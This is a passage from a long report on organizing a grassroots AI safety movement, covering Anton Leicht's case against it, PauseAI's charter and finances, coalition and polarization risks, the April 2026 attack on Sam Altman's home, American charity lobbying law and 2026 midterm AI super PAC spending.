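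A volunteer who wants to state the main danger first would start with that fear and the proposal for a pause. The nurse laughs and says that her ward is three nurses short tonight. He asks what has to happen before her hospital can give patients a new drug, and she describes the trials. He tells her that no American law requires a company to prove a frontier AI system safe before training it, and that he'd like one. The comparison connects the danger to something she knows well, which fits the research on self-reference. He then invites her to the same meeting.

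The volunteer who begins with the software may enjoy the nurse's agreement so much that he never gets to frontier AI. The one who begins with extinction may lose her attention in the first ten seconds, and he needs to be able to hear her laugh without lecturing her.

A few local groups could find out which opening works better by tossing a coin before each conversation to choose one, then counting who comes to the meeting. If one opening brought 20 percent of people and the other 10 percent, the groups would need about 200 conversations with each to have a good chance of detecting the difference. A month later, they could ask everyone who came what the group's goal is. If the nurses who first heard about the ward's software say it is better hospital software, the volunteers will know that those nurses didn't take in the rest of the conversation.

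## Keeping a broad movement on its purpose

Some people who share the AI safety advocates' fears think a large movement would probably either drift gradually from its founding purpose or be captured by people with a different one. If several hundred nurses join a campaign for a pause because of the software on their wards, for example, they may reasonably want it to work on hospital software instead.

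### The case against building a movement

Anton Leicht, a commentator on AI policy, made the most detailed version of this argument in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* in September 2025. Yudkowsky and Soares were about to publish their book, and PauseAI had recently made national headlines in Britain with a campaign against Google DeepMind. Leicht thought such efforts would probably do more harm than good, even by the advocates' own standards. He valued the public's existing support for AI regulation, but he didn't want organizations to build a movement around it.

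Leicht argues that people who join a movement commit to a vague idea and a few specific demands. They judge success by those demands, so changing them can feel like betrayal. But useful AI policy keeps changing. Advocates might once have built a movement around stopping at the level of GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, or around rules for models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. By 2025, Leicht considered both demands unworkable. The right rules also depend on how good Chinese models are and on how companies divide their computing power between training models and running them. Thousands of people who have marched for a demand can't drop it as easily as a small policy group, which can change its mind in a week.

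Leicht thinks Britain's campaign to leave the European Union worked because it had one very large goal that appealed to people for different reasons. AI safety groups were asking for things like company transparency and whistleblower protection, which few people will march for.

A pause on frontier AI is the kind of large goal that Leicht thought was missing, and it doesn't contain a number that can go out of date. Experts can revise the definition of frontier AI while volunteers keep campaigning for the same goal. The idea has also gained support since he wrote. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban artificial superintelligence and temporarily pause advanced AI development. Later that month Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI developers must slow down. Irreplaceable quoted both Sanders and Amodei to recruit people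 for its October walkout.

But legislators can easily answer a simple demand with the wrong law. A legislator who hears "freeze AI" could vote for a six-month study and tell the crowd she had listened. Leicht expected this, because many measures respond to a general wish for regulation without making frontier AI safer. A movement can reduce the problem by having people it trusts read each bill and announce whether it amounts to a pause. Those people would mostly be policy experts, so members would still depend on the insiders.

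Members also need a way to tell whether they are winning. Road safety campaigners can count deaths. If deaths stop falling after a seat belt law, they can turn to speed limits without seeming to give up. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction this way, and Leicht warns that some apparent victories could be setbacks. Companies might stop releasing their most advanced models but keep using them internally. The public would then see fewer dangerous products, but outsiders could no longer examine the systems.

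ControlAI can count the politicians who support its position, and a pause would be a public event. These milestones help keep volunteers motivated. But they measure support, and Leicht's point is hard to answer because support could rise for years while AI became more dangerous.

### When other grievances take over

Leicht also thought that a movement could grow only by drawing on worries about jobs, the environment and big companies. These worries are more popular than the argument about extinction and easier to turn into laws, so he expected them to increasingly determine what the movement did. He feared that it would become an "everything bagel of populist commitments."

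PauseAI's London march in February 2026 brought together people with many such worries. PauseAI organized it with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants legally binding citizens' assemblies to decide how companies should develop AI. Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’* describes picture-book authors angry that AI companies had used their work, many people worried about data centers and water, and a speaker on corporate power who hardly mentioned AI. Pull the Plug counted 500 people over the day. PauseAI's leaders spoke about existential risk, and Fournes told the crowd that people with different concerns had "all arrived at the same conclusion: slow down." PauseAI drew the varied crowd Leicht had predicted without giving up its demand.

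A protest that keeps to its purpose may stay small. In March, the Stop the AI Race protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office focused on superintelligence. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* puts the crowd at between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white.

Alex McCoy, who leads work with the left at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will pass AI laws shaped by organized constituencies, and that it will leave out AI safety advocates' concerns if they stay out of politics. John Sherman, who runs the AI Risk Network, is mainly worried about extinction but thinks advocates must take "side roads" to reach people. McCoy blames job losses, surveillance and data centers on a small group of investors and executives who answer to nobody. That view at least gives the groups a common opponent.

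The best evidence for Leicht's fear comes from Washington. In June 2026 Representatives Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte published a draft law that would have turned the most ambitious state rules on frontier AI into federal ones, with stronger enforcement and more money for the government's AI testing center. In exchange, it would have overridden many state laws on AI development. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a leading AI safety lobbying group, ran ads against Trahan. According to Leicht's *The Flood*, the ads did not mention the draft's safety measures and linked the loss of state laws to murders and school shootings.

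Leicht attributes this partly to an alliance that AI safety groups joined in 2025 to defeat a federal moratorium on state AI laws. The alliance also included child safety groups, unions and right-wing populists, most of whom would never trade state laws for narrow gains on frontier AI. Its members could easily oppose a bill together but would have struggled to agree on one to support.

Leicht liked the draft, and he concedes that it would probably have failed anyway. AI safety groups also had their own reason to oppose it, since SB 53 is a state law. More importantly, the organizations involved were mostly run by professionals with offices in Washington, so the episode is weak evidence against organizing ordinary members, though it is fairly good evidence that alliances limit what AI safety groups can do. A few thousand members who had learned to ask what a bill does about frontier AI might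 even have made that question harder for the lobbyists to ignore.

### When real concern looks manufactured

Leicht feared that movement-building would make even genuine concern about AI look like astroturfing, in which a campaign designed and paid for from above is presented as spontaneous public feeling. He pointed to the 2025 fight over a moratorium on state AI laws, which 99 senators voted to remove from a bill. Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, and Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican, had spoken against it, and senators believed the public anger was real. If AI safety donors had spent the previous year building a movement on the right, the moratorium's supporters could have dismissed the angry calls as the donors' work.

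Congressional staff treat letters as a sample of opinion. Suppose an office gets 500 letters about AI, and its staff assume that one in a hundred worried voters writes unprompted. They would estimate that 50,000 voters are worried. If they learn that an organization recruited every writer, they may have evidence of only 500 worried voters. They might also begin to doubt letters that nobody had organized.

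But legislators can also read polls, and in November 2026 they could see how their own voters had decided local questions on data centers. Writing a letter, even at an organizer's request, takes some effort, unlike answering a poll. Unions pay organizers too, and few politicians dismiss union members' votes as fake for that reason.

Organizing becomes astroturfing when organizers hide who designed the campaign or paid for it. An AI safety group can publish its donors' names, let members write letters in their own words, and identify its paid staff as paid, but this won't stop opponents from accusing it of astroturfing. They can cite the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), which reported in April that wealthy technology donors had spent hundreds of millions of dollars over a decade urging elite institutions to take existential risk seriously. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars*, an article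 in a partisan newsletter, attacked Humans First as a creation of effective altruists and "not a grassroots uprising." Leicht was right that opponents would say this, but there is little evidence on whether legislators have believed it.

### Narrow groups with their own causes

Leicht proposed separate organizations that each speak for particular people about their own concerns, instead of one broad movement. His example was Encode, the youth group, which had made progress by campaigning for laws against child sexual abuse material. Others could represent workers facing automation or artists whose work AI companies had copied. Such a group can't easily drift from AI safety because that was never its main purpose. If it embarrassed itself, the public would be less likely to blame AI safety researchers.

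Someone would still have to ask for limits on frontier AI, because an artists' group could reasonably stop once it won payments for its members. Leicht's plan works only if the laws that narrow groups win also help control more powerful systems. Advocates who want to start with nearer harms rely on the same unproven assumption. The plan could also make the astroturfing problem worse. If AI safety donors quietly set up a group for artists, they would be hiding more than PauseAI does, since PauseAI's name makes its goal clear.

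The plan looks better when the group already exists. Randi Weingarten leads a union that AI safety donors did not create, and she called for a pause in December 2026 while continuing to fight for teachers' other interests. By then Leicht had broadened his position. In *The Flood*, he asked for many separate organizations with different politics and strategies, and told donors to fund groups calling for a pause if they found those groups convincing.

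### How PauseAI protects its purpose

PauseAI (2026) set out its rules in a charter dated March 26. The organization is a federation of local groups and chapters that share a mission, values and a message but keep "significant local autonomy." People can start a local group informally, but they need approval from their country's chapter leader or an organizing director before using PauseAI's resources or appearing on its website. Full chapters have to show that they can run long campaigns and consistently uphold PauseAI's standards. In return, they get more support and take on more responsibility for the movement's reputation.

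The federation also has one main demand, a pause on the most powerful AI systems until binding international safety standards are in place. De Simone told Transformer that PauseAI US, the separate American group, similarly welcomes people who worry about AI for any reason, provided they agree with its proposed solutions. An illustrator and a computer scientist who fears extinction can therefore belong to the same group. If the illustrator proposes a campaign for copyright payments, the chair can turn it down without arguing about whether her worry is valid.

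These rules can make it harder for local groups to recruit. For example, a PauseAI group in a town that is fighting a data center might want to put PauseAI's name on a leaflet about the town's wells, because the neighbors who read it could be its best recruits. If the national leader refuses, the group loses that chance to reach them. If she agrees, she will find it harder to explain to another group why it can't campaign on rents.

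Her power also depends on how much the group needs her. A new group of six people wants the leaflets and the listing on the website. A group with 80 members, its own money and a meeting room could leave and continue under another name. A union branch or a parish would never ask for approval, because it has its own rules and leaders. PauseAI's safeguards can keep its own groups focused on a pause, but they don't help much in the organizations where advocates hope to find most new people.

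### What members have to agree on

PauseAI requires people to agree on a demand but lets them differ about the reasons. Other campaigns have tried different terms. Katja Grace, who has led large surveys of AI researchers, proposed one such group, Firebell, in November 2026.

| Campaign | What supporters have to share | What they can disagree about |
|---|---|---|
| PauseAI | A demand for a pause | Why they want it |
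| Declaration of March 2026 | The principle that humans should stay in charge of AI | Party, religion and most details of policy |
| Walkout of October 20, 2026 | The slogan "Freeze AI Now" | Which harm matters most |
| Populist-left strategy | Opposition to the AI companies' power | Which harm matters most |
| Firebell | The belief that AI is a dire threat and an emergency | What governments should do about it |

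*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* has the widest range of supporters. Besides the unions, Christian leaders and AI safety groups, they include the Institute for Family Studies (a conservative research group) and Progressive Democrats of America. Organizations could sign without agreeing on what to do next. A bill like the Trahan and Obernolte draft would probably divide them, because some would accept the loss of state laws in exchange for limits on frontier AI and others would not.

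The October walkout required people to turn up, and its supporters came from a narrower range. Most of the 22 partners Irreplaceable listed were progressive groups, such as the Women's March, the Sunrise Movement (young climate activists) and Schools Drop ICE. The list included neither PauseAI nor PauseAI US. Only three of the 22 (Evitable, Public Citizen and UltraViolet) also appear among the more than 40 organizations shown on the declaration's website.

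Its central demand was clear, but the reasons behind it were much more varied. Boston 25 News' *Boston-area college students plan walkout calling for freeze on AI development* (2026) described a call for a national freeze and greater public oversight, and according to KQED, activists wanted the pause to give the public and Congress time to set rules. NewsRadio 560 WHYN's *Boston-Area College Students To Participate In Nationwide Demonstration On A-I Development* (2026) reported that speakers were expected to raise jobs, the economy, democracy, the environment and public safety. Irreplaceable's website quoted AI company employees who feared that AI would kill everyone, while one sign outside OpenAI's office read "Water For People, Not Data Centers."

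A national turnout figure is hard to find, so it isn't clear whether having so many partners drew more people than AI safety groups could have drawn alone. In San Francisco it apparently didn't, since the March protest against superintelligence was at least as large, though that protest had the advantage of being held on a Saturday.

*I was Zohran's campaign manager* (themayadecline, 2026) makes the strongest case for working mainly with the left. Its writer, a former manager of New York mayor Zohran Mamdani's general election campaign, argues that AI safety is a fight to limit corporate power. Any rule that seriously reduces extinction risk will also reduce AI companies' profits, so advocates shouldn't expect even Anthropic to support it. Laws on chatbots in schools or compensation for lost jobs would cut into the same profits, and would also make society better able to withstand a catastrophe.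 The former manager adds that unions and the populist left have fought companies this way for generations and know how to win.

SB 1047 supports part of this, since large AI companies fought even a moderate bill. But people can oppose the companies without knowing what to do about dangerous AI. A government could take over the AI companies, run them without seeking profit and still build a system that it couldn't control. People who had joined to fight billionaires might see the takeover as a victory. Even committed socialists may not agree on the problem. Capelouto (2026), in *How AI divided New York’s democratic socialists*, found that members all thought the industry was bad but disagreed about why.

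Firebell, a movement proposed by Grace (2026) in *Memo*, would keep its purpose by asking everyone to endorse the same simple statement. Members would act as a human fire alarm by telling friends and politicians about the danger, recruiting more members, and perhaps ringing real bells across a city at eight every night. Grace expects a single statement to limit changes in the message and make it easier to enforce. The statement would probably keep the movement on its purpose, because a person who cares only about water has no reason to sign. For the same reason, Firebell would have to recruit with the message that did worst in the British and American tests. A legislator could also agree that there was an emergency and do nothing, because the statement wouldn't ask her for anything in particular. Grace was still collecting comments in late November and had not settled the wording.

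### Left and right

A law that only one party supports can be repealed when the other takes power. Congress passed its largest climate law in 2022 without a single Republican vote, and a Republican Congress repealed much of it in 2025. De Simone told Transformer that climate change had become politically polarized in the United States and that AI safety advocates must avoid this "at all costs." A pause would be especially vulnerable to polarization because most laws need 60 votes to get through the Senate, and a formal treaty with China would need two thirds of senators. If a pause would end when the other party won an election, companies would also have a reason to wait it out.

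In *The current AI strategic landscape*, an experienced left-wing campaigner considers a left-right split very dangerous and almost inevitable, but has "zero interest in pretending" to be conservative. Pretending would probably fail anyway, because conservative churchgoers would notice if an activist had learned their phrases for the occasion.

Advocates could therefore have separate groups for different political camps, each making the case in its own terms. Bannon and Blackburn's part in defeating the moratorium suggests that conservatives will work against AI companies when their own leaders ask them to. Leicht also favors this approach, because he thinks AI safety is easy to attack when only a few similar organizations represent it. But these groups will sometimes contradict each other in public. For example, a conservative group might want the military to supervise frontier AI while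 a left-wing group marches against military AI. The groups would need to agree on at least one demand, such as a pause, and stay in touch enough to avoid blocking each other's bills.

The populist-left strategy could still help pass laws in states that Democrats control, and it may bring in union members who would find a carefully neutral group boring. As the main strategy for a national law, it would have to win over the many people who fear AI but dislike the left. An organizer in a politically mixed union branch would do better not to mention Mamdani.

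### Violence

Leicht's remaining objection was that the public would judge everyone in AI safety by a movement's worst moments. Most people know little about the subject, so a shocking protest could easily become the main thing they had heard about it. Opponents would also use any connection, such as a shared donor, to blame researchers and policy groups.

Early on April 10, 2026, some months after the late-2025 lockdown at OpenAI's offices, somebody threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in, and reportedly found a list of other AI executives' home addresses in his backpack. According to Transformer, he had written about extinction risk online and had reportedly posted 34 messages in PauseAI's public chat forum over a couple of years.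 Within two days police also arrested two people over a shooting at Altman's house, but they reportedly had no connection to him and were soon released while the investigation continued.

PauseAI condemned the attack and said violence was "antithetical to everything we stand for." It also forbids its members from breaking the law. Anyone can write in a public forum, so 34 messages are weak evidence that the man took part in PauseAI's work. But few people who read a headline will make that distinction, and a rule for members can't restrain someone who only reads the forum.

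Loose language from inside the movement is easier to prevent. The Center for AI Safety parted with Sherman about two weeks after hiring him to lead its public engagement, when clips surfaced of him saying the proper reaction to the AI race was to "burn" the labs down. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that the public would want to shut the companies down. An organizer who tells people a few named executives may kill their children should be more careful than Sherman was. She can talk about companies and laws instead of individuals, give worried people something lawful to do the same week, and contact the police if someone starts asking where an executive lives.

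Organizing might also prevent some violence. Transformer argues that it gives angry people a better outlet, and that decades of warnings about climate change have led to few attacks on oil executives. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because climate activists rarely claim that one company's next product could kill everyone. But the warnings about AI are already public, and AI companies' own staff repeat them. A lonely young man can read them whether or not PauseAI has a chapter in his town, but if he goes to a weekly meeting, someone there might notice that he is in trouble.

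### Whether radical groups help moderate ones

Researchers call the most confrontational part of a movement its radical flank. Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab told Transformer that a radical flank can help by making people think about an issue, or harm the whole movement, particularly if someone turns violent. She cited Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads to demand better home insulation. The public disliked the roadblocks, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits Insulate Britain with drawing far more attention to insulation, which more moderate groups used to win policy changes.

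Experiments support the idea that radicals can make moderates look better. Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical Flanks of Social Movements Can Increase Support for Moderate Factions*, described animal rights or climate groups to 2,772 people. Participants supported a moderate group more when they also read about a group that used radical tactics, because the moderate one then seemed less extreme. Radical aims alone did not have this effect.

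A study of a real campaign found a similar result. Ostarek, Simpson, Rogers and colleagues (2024) surveyed about 1,400 British adults before and after the climate group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London. People who became more aware of Just Stop Oil tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a much more moderate group. The study had no control group, and other climate news could have affected both changes.

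Chenoweth and Schock (2015) compared more than a hundred nonviolent campaigns to overthrow governments or end occupations, some of which took place alongside an armed group fighting for the same cause. The armed groups did not consistently help or harm the nonviolent campaigns' chances of success, but they tended to reduce the number of people who took part. Violence could therefore keep away many of the nurses and churchgoers that an AI safety movement hopes to bring in.

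For radicals to help moderates, people also have to be able to tell them apart. Participants in the experiments read clear descriptions of two groups, and Friends of the Earth had been well known in Britain for decades. Few people could say how Stop AI differs from PauseAI, or how PauseAI differs from PauseAI US, and the same speakers often appear at different groups' events. Leicht thinks this confusion, together with shared donors, will prevent AI safety groups from benefiting from radicals. A local organizer can reduce the confusion by telling her union branch or congregation early on what her group will never do, so that they know this before they read about someone else doing it.

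## Skills, volunteers, money and time

An AI safety group that wants to explain itself to a union branch needs someone who can get invited, hold the members' attention and come back the next month. Few groups have many people who can do this, or the money to hire one. Some advocates also doubt there is time to train them.

### Whether AI safety advocates can organize

The advocate who proposed going into unions and churches admits that AI safety people are probably at a disadvantage there. The advocate guesses that they lack an activist tradition, know little about social movements, and have few ties to the wider population. The advocate's small circle is mostly highly educated people who aren't activists.

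Surveys of effective altruists have repeatedly found that they are mostly young, male, white and left of center, and that nearly all have been to university. The surveys leave out the climate and labor organizers who have taken up AI since 2025, and they don't show how many respondents have organizing experience, such as running a tenants' meeting. But people mostly recruit people they know, so a community like this will have trouble recruiting people in working-class jobs such as bus driving.

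AI safety groups have practice at running events for one another. In *We want to run AI safety events for you!*, andrewxcai, Sefika and colleagues (2026) offered to plan free events for understaffed organizations, without charging for their work. The four undergraduates had organized a weekend retreat for 50 people and founded AI safety groups at two universities. Most of the events they suggest, such as retreats and hackathons, would bring together people who are already interested. People who can book a hall and order food will also be useful to a church group, but it is harder to get the first thirty parishioners to come.

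Groups may also be looking for the wrong skills. PauseAI US has advertised for volunteers "with knowledge of AI governance" to run its local groups, and said that a few months of campus organizing would be enough experience. A hospital group might do better with a nurse whom the other nurses already trust, since she could learn the main arguments about AI in a few weeks, while an AI policy student would need much longer to earn that trust.

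Someone in AI safety told the proposal's author that bad organizing could do more harm than none. The author replied that such fears are overrated, and that a clumsy action will usually have no effect unless it is violent or destructive. That is probably true of an afternoon of leafleting, but less so in a town with one labor council, where a volunteer who lectures the delegates may keep a better speaker from being invited for years. New organizers should therefore practice on people whose support matters less, and let someone experienced make the first visit to an important group.

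The proposed remedy is a program that pairs AI safety people with experienced organizers from other causes. Some of those organizers are already in effective altruism, where many people work on animal welfare and have run campaigns against food companies. But a mentor from the labor movement would often be more useful, because organizers have to win over a union branch member by member, whereas a few dozen committed activists can embarrass a supermarket chain.

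Several groups have brought in experienced people without a formal program. Jon Warnow came to Humans in Control from the climate movement, and PauseAI says it deliberately hired experienced movement builders after changing its leadership in December 2025. Hiring is quicker than mentoring, but it costs money, and the new organizer still has to get to know local people.

### A local leader's week

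PauseAI US describes running a local group as a volunteer role that takes 5 to 10 hours a week. According to PauseAI's organizing guide, a leader starts a group chat, finds a partner to share the work, gets some training and writes a campaign plan. The leader then recruits volunteers, meets each of them to find out what they would enjoy doing, and runs weekly or monthly team meetings of about an hour.

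The guide includes a sample plan for persuading a member of Congress and two senators to publicly support a treaty that halts frontier AI development. The group would publish 10 opinion pieces or letters in local newspapers and get constituents to make 50 phone calls and send 50 letters. Elsewhere the guide suggests a team of 10 volunteers.

A leader with 10 volunteers would soon run short of time. If she talks with each of them for half an hour every two weeks and spends two hours preparing and running a weekly meeting, she uses an average of four and a half hours a week. If she has five hours a week, that leaves 30 minutes for everything else. Even with ten hours, she could not also write to newspapers, visit other groups, lobby congressional offices and plan events. PauseAI therefore advises giving each of those jobs to a different volunteer.

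The guide also advises the leader to send exact directions, because a surprising number of newcomers give up if they can't find the group's table inside a building. She can often get a free room in a library, town hall or church. Volunteers drift away when they don't like their tasks, so she shouldn't ask someone who enjoys organizing protests to write opinion pieces. Some will leave anyway, so she should recruit all year to replace them.

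The sample targets cover letters, calls and articles but not how many people have learned to lead, so a very capable leader could meet most of them by working harder herself, as the lone wolves did in the weaker chapters Hahrie Han studied. She could add a target such as having three volunteers each run a meeting without her by the end of the year.

PauseAI expects its national groups to coach their local ones, and its central office gives the national groups flyers, digital tools, advice and small grants. Volunteers run most of the national groups. In Germany, a full-time volunteer plans a new group's first event with local people, travels to their city and helps them hand out leaflets. If the group's leader later leaves, the national chapter tries to keep the group going. Few people can afford to work full-time without pay, so other countries may struggle to copy this.

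### What PauseAI has built

PauseAI is the best test so far of what a volunteer movement about AI can do with very little money. One person founded it in May 2023, and by mid-2026 it had groups in more than 15 countries. It had spent under $600,000 in total, which is roughly $200,000 a year, or about $13,000 a year per country.

Its main achievements, by its own account, came in 2026. In February, about 80 people from 15 countries attended its training in Brussels, and some of them founded a Belgian group within weeks. About 300 people joined its march in London that month, its largest protest until then. Twelve national groups ran a joint campaign around an AI summit in India and sent thousands of emails to politicians in 14 countries. The German chapter has briefed more than 40 members of the national parliament.

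The French chapter has gone furthest toward supporting itself. It has more than a hundred paying members and its own paid staff, and it started ten local groups in about six months. It also ran a campaign that focused first on jobs and then on catastrophic risk, during which it held simultaneous demonstrations in three cities and found six partner organizations. PauseAI estimates that the campaign led to more than 1,000 emails to politicians.

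PauseAI does a lot for its budget, but the budget leaves out most of the labor. Maxime Fournes, now the chief executive, worked full-time for two years without pay, and many others volunteered in the evenings. PauseAI could not count how many people took part in its campaigns until it adopted a new emailing tool in 2026. As a result, it has little data on whether its early volunteers stayed or changed any legislator's mind, though it can show donors how many countries it reached.

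Fournes is more than 80 percent confident that with ten times the resources PauseAI could build a large and effective movement in under two years, partly because so many people are waiting to join. About 200 people a month apply to volunteer, which PauseAI says is more than it can take in. If that is right, money for organizers would help quickly, because they could follow up with applicants. But an application takes a few minutes, and a group in a new city can still collapse when its one reliable volunteer moves away, as several of PauseAI's early groups did.

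PauseAI warned that its money would last only until October 2026 and said it needed $300,000 a year to keep its executive team. With about $1 million, it would hire two regional organizers, a policy director, an operations director and a fundraiser. With $3.5 million, it would have five regional organizers and could pay for advertising.

It isn't clear whether the central office obtained the $300,000. The British chapter was still marching in late November, but this is little evidence about the central office's finances, because national groups raise some of their own money and often have their own legal status.

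### Why donors hold back

Other grassroots groups are short of money too. Gates (2026) gathered descriptions of the main ones in late November for *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, which calls grassroots advocacy arguably the most underfunded part of AI safety, given how urgent and promising it is. Most of the groups wrote their own descriptions, and nobody independently checked their claims. Gates founded Humans in Control, and so has inside knowledge but is not a neutral judge.

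Gates warns that groups short of money start to make smaller plans. An organizer who doesn't know whether she will have a salary in March won't book a hall for May. She may also spend so much time applying for grants that she neglects the volunteers whose work would impress a donor.

AI safety as a whole has money. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, runs on a $36 million grant. That is 60 times what PauseAI spent in its first three years. A group that has spent a year getting to know bus drivers has less to show a foundation than a research group, which can be judged by its papers. Some donors also share Leicht's worry that a movement could do harm.

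A few donors also make most of the funding decisions. Around the start of 2025, Todd estimated in *It looks like there are some good funding opportunities in AI safety* that more than half of philanthropic money for AI safety came from Good Ventures, a foundation advised by Open Philanthropy (now called Coefficient Giving). Good Ventures had recently stopped funding several kinds of work, including many Republican-leaning think tanks. Groups it turns down may have few other donors to ask.

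Much of the donors' wealth also depends on AI companies. Stan expected the next wave of safety funding to follow the stock market listings of AI companies, and Anthropic has since gone public. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that some of the largest donors are heavily invested in AI, and asks what would happen if the companies lost 80 percent of their value within two years. Some activists would see such a crash as their best chance to press the weakened companies, but it would also make their donors poorer. A successful pause might have a similar effect. A donor with AI shares may sincerely want a pause, but would probably have less to give after one.

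Funders outside AI safety have their own priorities. In September 2026 the *Open Call for Proposals* from Humanity AI, an initiative led by ten foundations, invited American communities to apply for a share of $10 million, in grants of $75,000 to $1 million lasting up to three years. Applicants have to work on education, labor, or the arts and culture, and the people most affected by AI have to set the goals. A union that wants to restrict surveillance at work would fit well, but a group that has already decided to campaign for a pause in AI development would have to change its purpose to suit the grant.

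### American charity law

Under American tax law, donors can deduct gifts to a 501(c)(3) charity from their taxable income, but the charity may do only limited lobbying and can't support candidates. A 501(c)(4) organization can lobby without limit for its cause and take some part in elections, but gifts to it aren't deductible. Private foundations usually face a penalty tax if they pay for lobbying directly, though they can give general support to a charity that lobbies.

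Most charities other than churches can choose a lobbying limit based on spending. It allows a group to spend 20 percent of the first $500,000 of its annual budget on lobbying, 15 percent of the next $500,000, and smaller shares of the rest. No more than a quarter of this allowance can go to grassroots lobbying, which means urging the general public to contact legislators about particular legislation. A charity with a budget of $1 million could therefore spend $175,000 on lobbying, including up to $43,750 on appeals to the public.

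These rules suit organizing better than advertising. If a charity asks its own members to write to Congress, the cost counts against the larger limit. Anyone who gives more than a token amount of money or time can count as a member. The limits apply to spending, so unpaid volunteers can write and call as much as they like. Training people to run meetings or explain AI to their coworkers isn't lobbying unless it promotes a position on legislation.

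The law therefore gives a cautious foundation reason to get legal advice, but it doesn't explain why grassroots groups have so little money. Gates says they lack both kinds of funding, and 501(c)(4) groups have no cap on lobbying. In 2026, many people who cared about AI safety also gave to election campaigns, though those donations aren't tax-deductible.

### Money in the 2026 midterms

Most of that election money went through super PACs, committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums as long as they don't coordinate with candidates. In *The AI factions*, Gage (2026) counted $72.3 million of super PAC spending on AI by November 6. The industry's committees spent $27.9 million of that. The other $44.4 million came from committees that want stronger rules, some worried about catastrophe and others mainly about the companies' power.

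Leading the Future, the AI industry's main political network, launched with more than $100 million. *AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reports that one of its largest donors, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, later withdrew a planned $25 million gift after his own staff protested. The published totals may understate what the industry spent. According to Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), which summarizes Sledge's analysis of campaign finance records for The Intercept (*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, 2026), the network moved more than $30 million through newly created Delaware corporations.

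The industry's threat brought in money for the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving because he didn't want politicians to fear "a very deep-pocketed and ruthless political entity." An election also gives donors a clear opponent and a fixed date, while someone who gives to a local organizer has neither and may wait years to learn whether the money did any good.

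Spending did not guarantee results for either side. The two largest networks spent $21.3 million supporting or opposing one House candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI bill in New York's legislature. He lost the Democratic primary in June. Leading the Future spent $8.2 million opposing him, according to Hashim and Irwin, so the network supporting him probably spent more. Bores said the spending had at least drawn attention to AI.

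In November, Leading the Future lost all three competitive general election races it entered. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that most Republicans backed by AI super PACs lost, including several the safety side had supported. All ten candidates targeted by the two committees most hostile to the companies also lost, but nine were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats. Gage warns that the money's effect is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

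Voters' own views may have mattered more than the advertising. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) partly credits anger over data centers for Democratic victories. Gage cites an NBC exit poll in which 56 percent of voters called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. In October, only 35 percent of adults had named AI among their most important issues, though the exit poll combined AI with data centers and used a less demanding measure of importance. The difference suggests that AI may be becoming more important to voters, at least where its nearer harms are concerned.

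The sums below show how little of the money reached local organizing. The spending on Bores overlaps with the committees' totals.

| What the money was for | Amount |
|---|---|
| PauseAI's first three years | Under $600,000 |
| PauseAI's most ambitious yearly plan | $3.5 million |
| Humanity AI's call for community projects | $10 million |
| Super PAC spending for and against Alex Bores | $21.3 million |
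| Industry super PACs, by November 6 | $27.9 million |
| Redwood Research's grant | $36 million |
| Super PACs favoring stronger AI rules, by November 6 | $44.4 million |

The political committees that favor stronger AI rules spent enough to fund PauseAI's most ambitious plan for more than 12 years. Giving the money to PauseAI might not have been a better use of it, because a friendly committee chair in Congress could be more useful than several hundred volunteers. But most of the advertising stopped on election day, and the candidates it helped will start voting on bills in January 2027. A super PAC can't bring 30 constituents to a town hall that March unless somebody has organized them.

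### How much time organizing needs

Some people at AI companies expect enormous changes before a new organizer could train many leaders. In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote that he now thought AI systems were more likely to become able to fully improve themselves in 2027 than in 2028. That week the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel described a friend at Anthropic who expected AI to beat humans at AI research within nine months. Hashim and Irwin reported both forecasts. If the friend is right, AI will reach that point by July 2027, a year before the teachers' union can vote on a pause at its next national convention.

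Funding takes time too, as Gates points out. A donor who decides in December to pay for a local organizer might send the grant in February. The group could hire someone by April, and she might need another six months to find and train her first leaders. Those leaders would start work in October 2027, three months after the date Patel's friend has in mind.

These forecasts change which kind of organizing is worth starting first. Organizing could still matter if the forecasts are right, because governments could restrict AI systems even after those systems had begun to outperform human researchers.

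| Time available | What organizers might have by then | Closest example |
|---|---|---|
| One year | Small teams in existing groups, meetings with legislators and a few local resolutions | The Pittsburgh coalition reached congressional staff within months |
| Three years | Groups in many cities, leaders who have trained others, and voters who question candidates in 2028 | PauseAI reached more than 15 countries in three years |
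| Ten years | Unions and churches with their own policies on AI, and enough lasting support to defend a treaty | The nuclear freeze campaign began seven years before the 1987 missile treaty |

The nuclear freeze campaign filled Central Park two years after Randall Forsberg's call for a freeze, which is a hopeful precedent. But the campaign could draw on churches and peace groups that had existed for decades, and AI safety advocates are still making first contact with most of the equivalent groups.

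A donor can use rough probabilities to choose between fast and slow projects. Suppose she thinks there is a 40 percent chance that governments and companies will make the decisive choices about frontier AI within a year, a 30 percent chance that they will make them in the following two years, and a 30 percent chance that they will take longer. A project that needs one year to become useful would be ready in time in 60 percent of cases, and one that needs three years in 30 percent. The slower project is the better choice only if it would do more than twice as much good when ready in time. Her percentages could easily be wrong, but the calculation shows that even someone who expects rapid change might put some money into slow work.

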